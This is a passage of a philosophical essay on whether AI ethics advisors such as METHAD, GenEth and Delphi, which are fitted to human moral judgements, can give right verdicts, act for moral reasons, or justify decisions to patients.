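Defenders of fitted models can also point out that human ethicists learn from others' judgements. Children learn what is fair largely from adults' verdicts, and students of medical ethics read casebooks much like METHAD's, so learning from verdicts can't disqualify a judge. But a student can later conclude that the casebook is wrong and give reasons. METHAD has no means of rejecting a label, so its developers have to reject the bad ones.

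If judgements are evidence, their strength depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose five ethicists judge a case independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is then right 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because they share a misconception, the majority is right 32% of the time. The ethicists might agree equally often in many such situations, so their agreement doesn't show how reliable they are. Kim and colleagues are wary for this reason. They describe GenEth as a hybrid because it relies on thoughtful, well-educated people, whose convictions Ross regarded as "the data of ethics", but they warn that irrelevant details influence intuitions, including those of professional ethicists.

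### What the labels would be evidence of

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral judgement right, or whether anything does. The main positions give labels different roles.

| View | What makes a verdict right | What labels are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Those facts, if the judges can detect them |
| Constructivism | The outcome of a suitable procedure, such as agreement under fair conditions | That outcome, if the judges worked under similar conditions |
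| Relativism | The standards of a particular society or group | That group's standards |
| Expressivism | No fact that the verdict reports, because calling an act wrong expresses an attitude | The labellers' attitudes |

For a realist, METHAD's labels are measurements of moral truth whose accuracy nobody knows. If 90% of them were right, a model that matched 75% of them could be right in anywhere from 65% to 85% of cases. Collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't reveal how many of the labels are right.

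Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes an approach closer to constructivism. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true moral principles. On this view, the original labels matter less than what people say about the system once they understand how it works. A hospital could show patients and staff how METHAD treats refusals, let them debate it, and ask whether they accept it as a fair policy.

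Relativism is the view most favourable to a fitted model, because it implies that a model matching a group's standards is right by those standards. But it is hard to identify a group whose standards the model matches. METHAD's casebooks come from several countries and three decades, and the Moral Machine model averages voters from all over the world, so quite possibly no society holds the resulting standards. A group can also misapply its own standards, as when people who believe in equal rights give a lower priority to a homeless man.

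On an expressivist view, a doctor who calls METHAD's verdict right is expressing her own approval of withholding the blood. Data about other people's attitudes may influence her, but it can't commit her to sharing them. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard still think some attitudes are better than others, for example because they are better informed, so they would give little weight to a label from someone who misunderstood the case.

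A developer can build a model without first choosing among these theories. But whichever theory the developer accepts, 75% agreement with casebook labels doesn't mean that METHAD is right in 75% of cases.

### Acting for the right reasons

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their first argument in two premises. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce such judgement to a list of principles, and the second is that people can't reduce it in this way. The second premise draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong when someone applies it mechanically.

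Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning weakens the first premise, since a program can infer patterns from cases without anyone writing down the principles. This is a good reply about programming, but a fitted map is still a fixed formula. McDowell's prediction holds for METHAD, whose fixed list of factors forces it to give the same answer whether or not the bleeding woman is about to give birth. A language model that accepts free text isn't tied to such a list.

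Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than people. A soldier with sound moral judgement might attack the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow or misreads the situation, while a machine that does not act for moral reasons might do so only 5% of the time. They think something would still be wrong with using the machine, as there would be with sending a sociopath to war, even one who followed every rule. They accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection. For the people in the line of fire, a fall from 20% to 5% seems large enough. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* similarly requires only that a machine perform better than the average human soldier.

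Don Howard and Ioan Muntean reject the demand for human-like inner states. In 2016 they proposed an artificial moral agent whose neural networks, improved by evolutionary search, learn from data on human behaviour to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. On their functional view, moral competence consists of dispositions that a machine can acquire this way. This makes the claim about moral reasons testable. If METHAD's output falls when a competent patient refuses, and stays the same when only her name changes, the refusal plays roughly the role in METHAD that a reason plays in a person.

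A model fitted to moral judgements does only part of what moral judgement involves. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as being about what is right or good, rather than about something simpler to which rightness or goodness might be reduced. METHAD learned to predict labels, and nothing in its design distinguishes "ethicists would oppose this" from "this is wrong". Meier denies that chatbots' answers to moral dilemmas are causally grounded in moral reasons. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) discusses the worry that robots lack empathy, which many people consider indispensable to moral decisions.

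These shortcomings matter less for an adviser than for a weapon, because a human still makes the decision. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes Burri's reply that a weapon needn't deliberate about morality if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions that are sufficient for force to be permissible. A hospital could restrict METHAD in the same way, but the doctor would then need reasons of her own. If she withholds the blood only because the output was 0.12, she does the right thing but not for the reason that makes it right, which is the woman's refusal.

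### What a patient can ask for

The patient can also reasonably ask for that reason. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, distinguish three kinds of justification. A belief is epistemically justified if the evidence or a reliable method supports it. A decision is normatively justified if it meets the relevant standards, which in medicine include the patient's own values. Interpersonal justification means giving someone the reasons for a decision in a way that lets her see why they support it.

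They illustrate the difference with a doctor who has known his patient for thirty years. He chooses her treatment without discussing it with her and tells her to trust him. He is right about what suits her, and she has good reason to believe him, but he has still made a decision that was hers to make. A reliable program that gives no reasons would put her in the same position.

In another of their cases, Hal and Sal have the same cancer and three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them six more months, with severe suffering. Hal has settled his affairs, but Sal's daughter is due to give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. The treatment is plausibly good for Sal and bad for Hal. METHAD lets Sal indicate that length of life matters more to her than quality, but she can't specify that the extra months are worth the pain only if they last until the birth. Muralidharan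 and colleagues doubt that designers can turn every such milestone into an input.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues set two goals for clinical ethics, accuracy and transparency, and say that a program should improve on what doctors and committees already achieve in both. They are more hopeful about transparency. If a committee thought METHAD gave beneficence too little weight in a case, it would have to explain why, so even advice it rejected could make the committee's reasoning clearer.

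Muralidharan and colleagues think that an explanation of how an algorithm works is the wrong kind of information for a patient, although Savulescu is an author of both papers. A weight can be a useful prompt for a committee, but telling the bleeding woman that autonomy had a weight of −1.0 would explain only how the program reached its output, not why her refusal should count so much.

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical "Justifiable AI", in which a second model generates an argument for the first model's recommendation. The argument doesn't have to describe how the first model reached it. This partly answers Meier's concern that a chatbot's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its answer, because doctor and patient can assess the argument on its merits. But a fluent program can also generate a plausible argument for a bad recommendation, and a sound argument in one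 case is little evidence that the next recommendation will be right.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, because trials showed it was effective. The comparison supports using an opaque program to detect tumours but not to give moral advice, because researchers can measure aspirin's effect on heart attacks but can only measure how often METHAD agrees with people's opinions.

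### A solution to a non-problem?

Sauerbrei and colleagues call METHAD "A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem" in the subtitle of *AIgorithmic Ethics*. The criticism is most convincing where staff want help with thinking, not a verdict. *Tragedy in moral case deliberation* describes meetings in which health-care workers discuss a case from their own experience with a facilitator, mainly to understand one another's views rather than to find a solution. *Bioethics education in clinical settings* adds that participants test moral judgements through dialogue and daily practice. A number from 0 to 1 would contribute little to such a meeting and might end the discussion early.

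Other situations call for a verdict, as when a doctor has to decide at night without a committee. But when a competent patient refuses treatment, the doctor doesn't need METHAD, because law and medical ethics already give a clear answer. A program would help most in cases that are both urgent and unsettled, but its accuracy is least certain there.

### What METHAD, GenEth and Delphi can each support

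The published tests directly support only agreement.

| | METHAD | GenEth | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Moderate, on 69 cases | High, but lower with outside ethicists | High on questions like those in its training data |
| Rightness | Only as far as someone can defend the labels | Plausible where ethicists agree and the rule survives criticism | Doubtful, given its prejudiced and inconsistent answers |
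| Moral reasons | Functional at most: it responds to refusals but not to danger to others | Its rule states the grounds, but people score the duties | Functional at most: it responds to context but also to irrelevant wording |
| Justified reliance | For teaching and as a prompt for discussion | In a narrow domain, once outsiders have checked the rule and the scoring | As a rough guide to its annotators' opinions |

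GenEth has the best chance of being right, because its rule is a statement that a critic can accept or reject without seeing the training cases. METHAD's weights and Delphi's network contain no such statement, so a critic has to argue about their verdicts one at a time.

Whether people can reasonably rely on a system also depends on how they use its output. If METHAD, like a reworded Delphi, only forecast what its labellers would say, the relevant test would be whether it agreed with them, and its developers have at least measured that. A doctor might reasonably use such a forecast to decide which cases to refer to the committee first, even if it were wrong a quarter of the time, but not to decide whether to give a patient blood.
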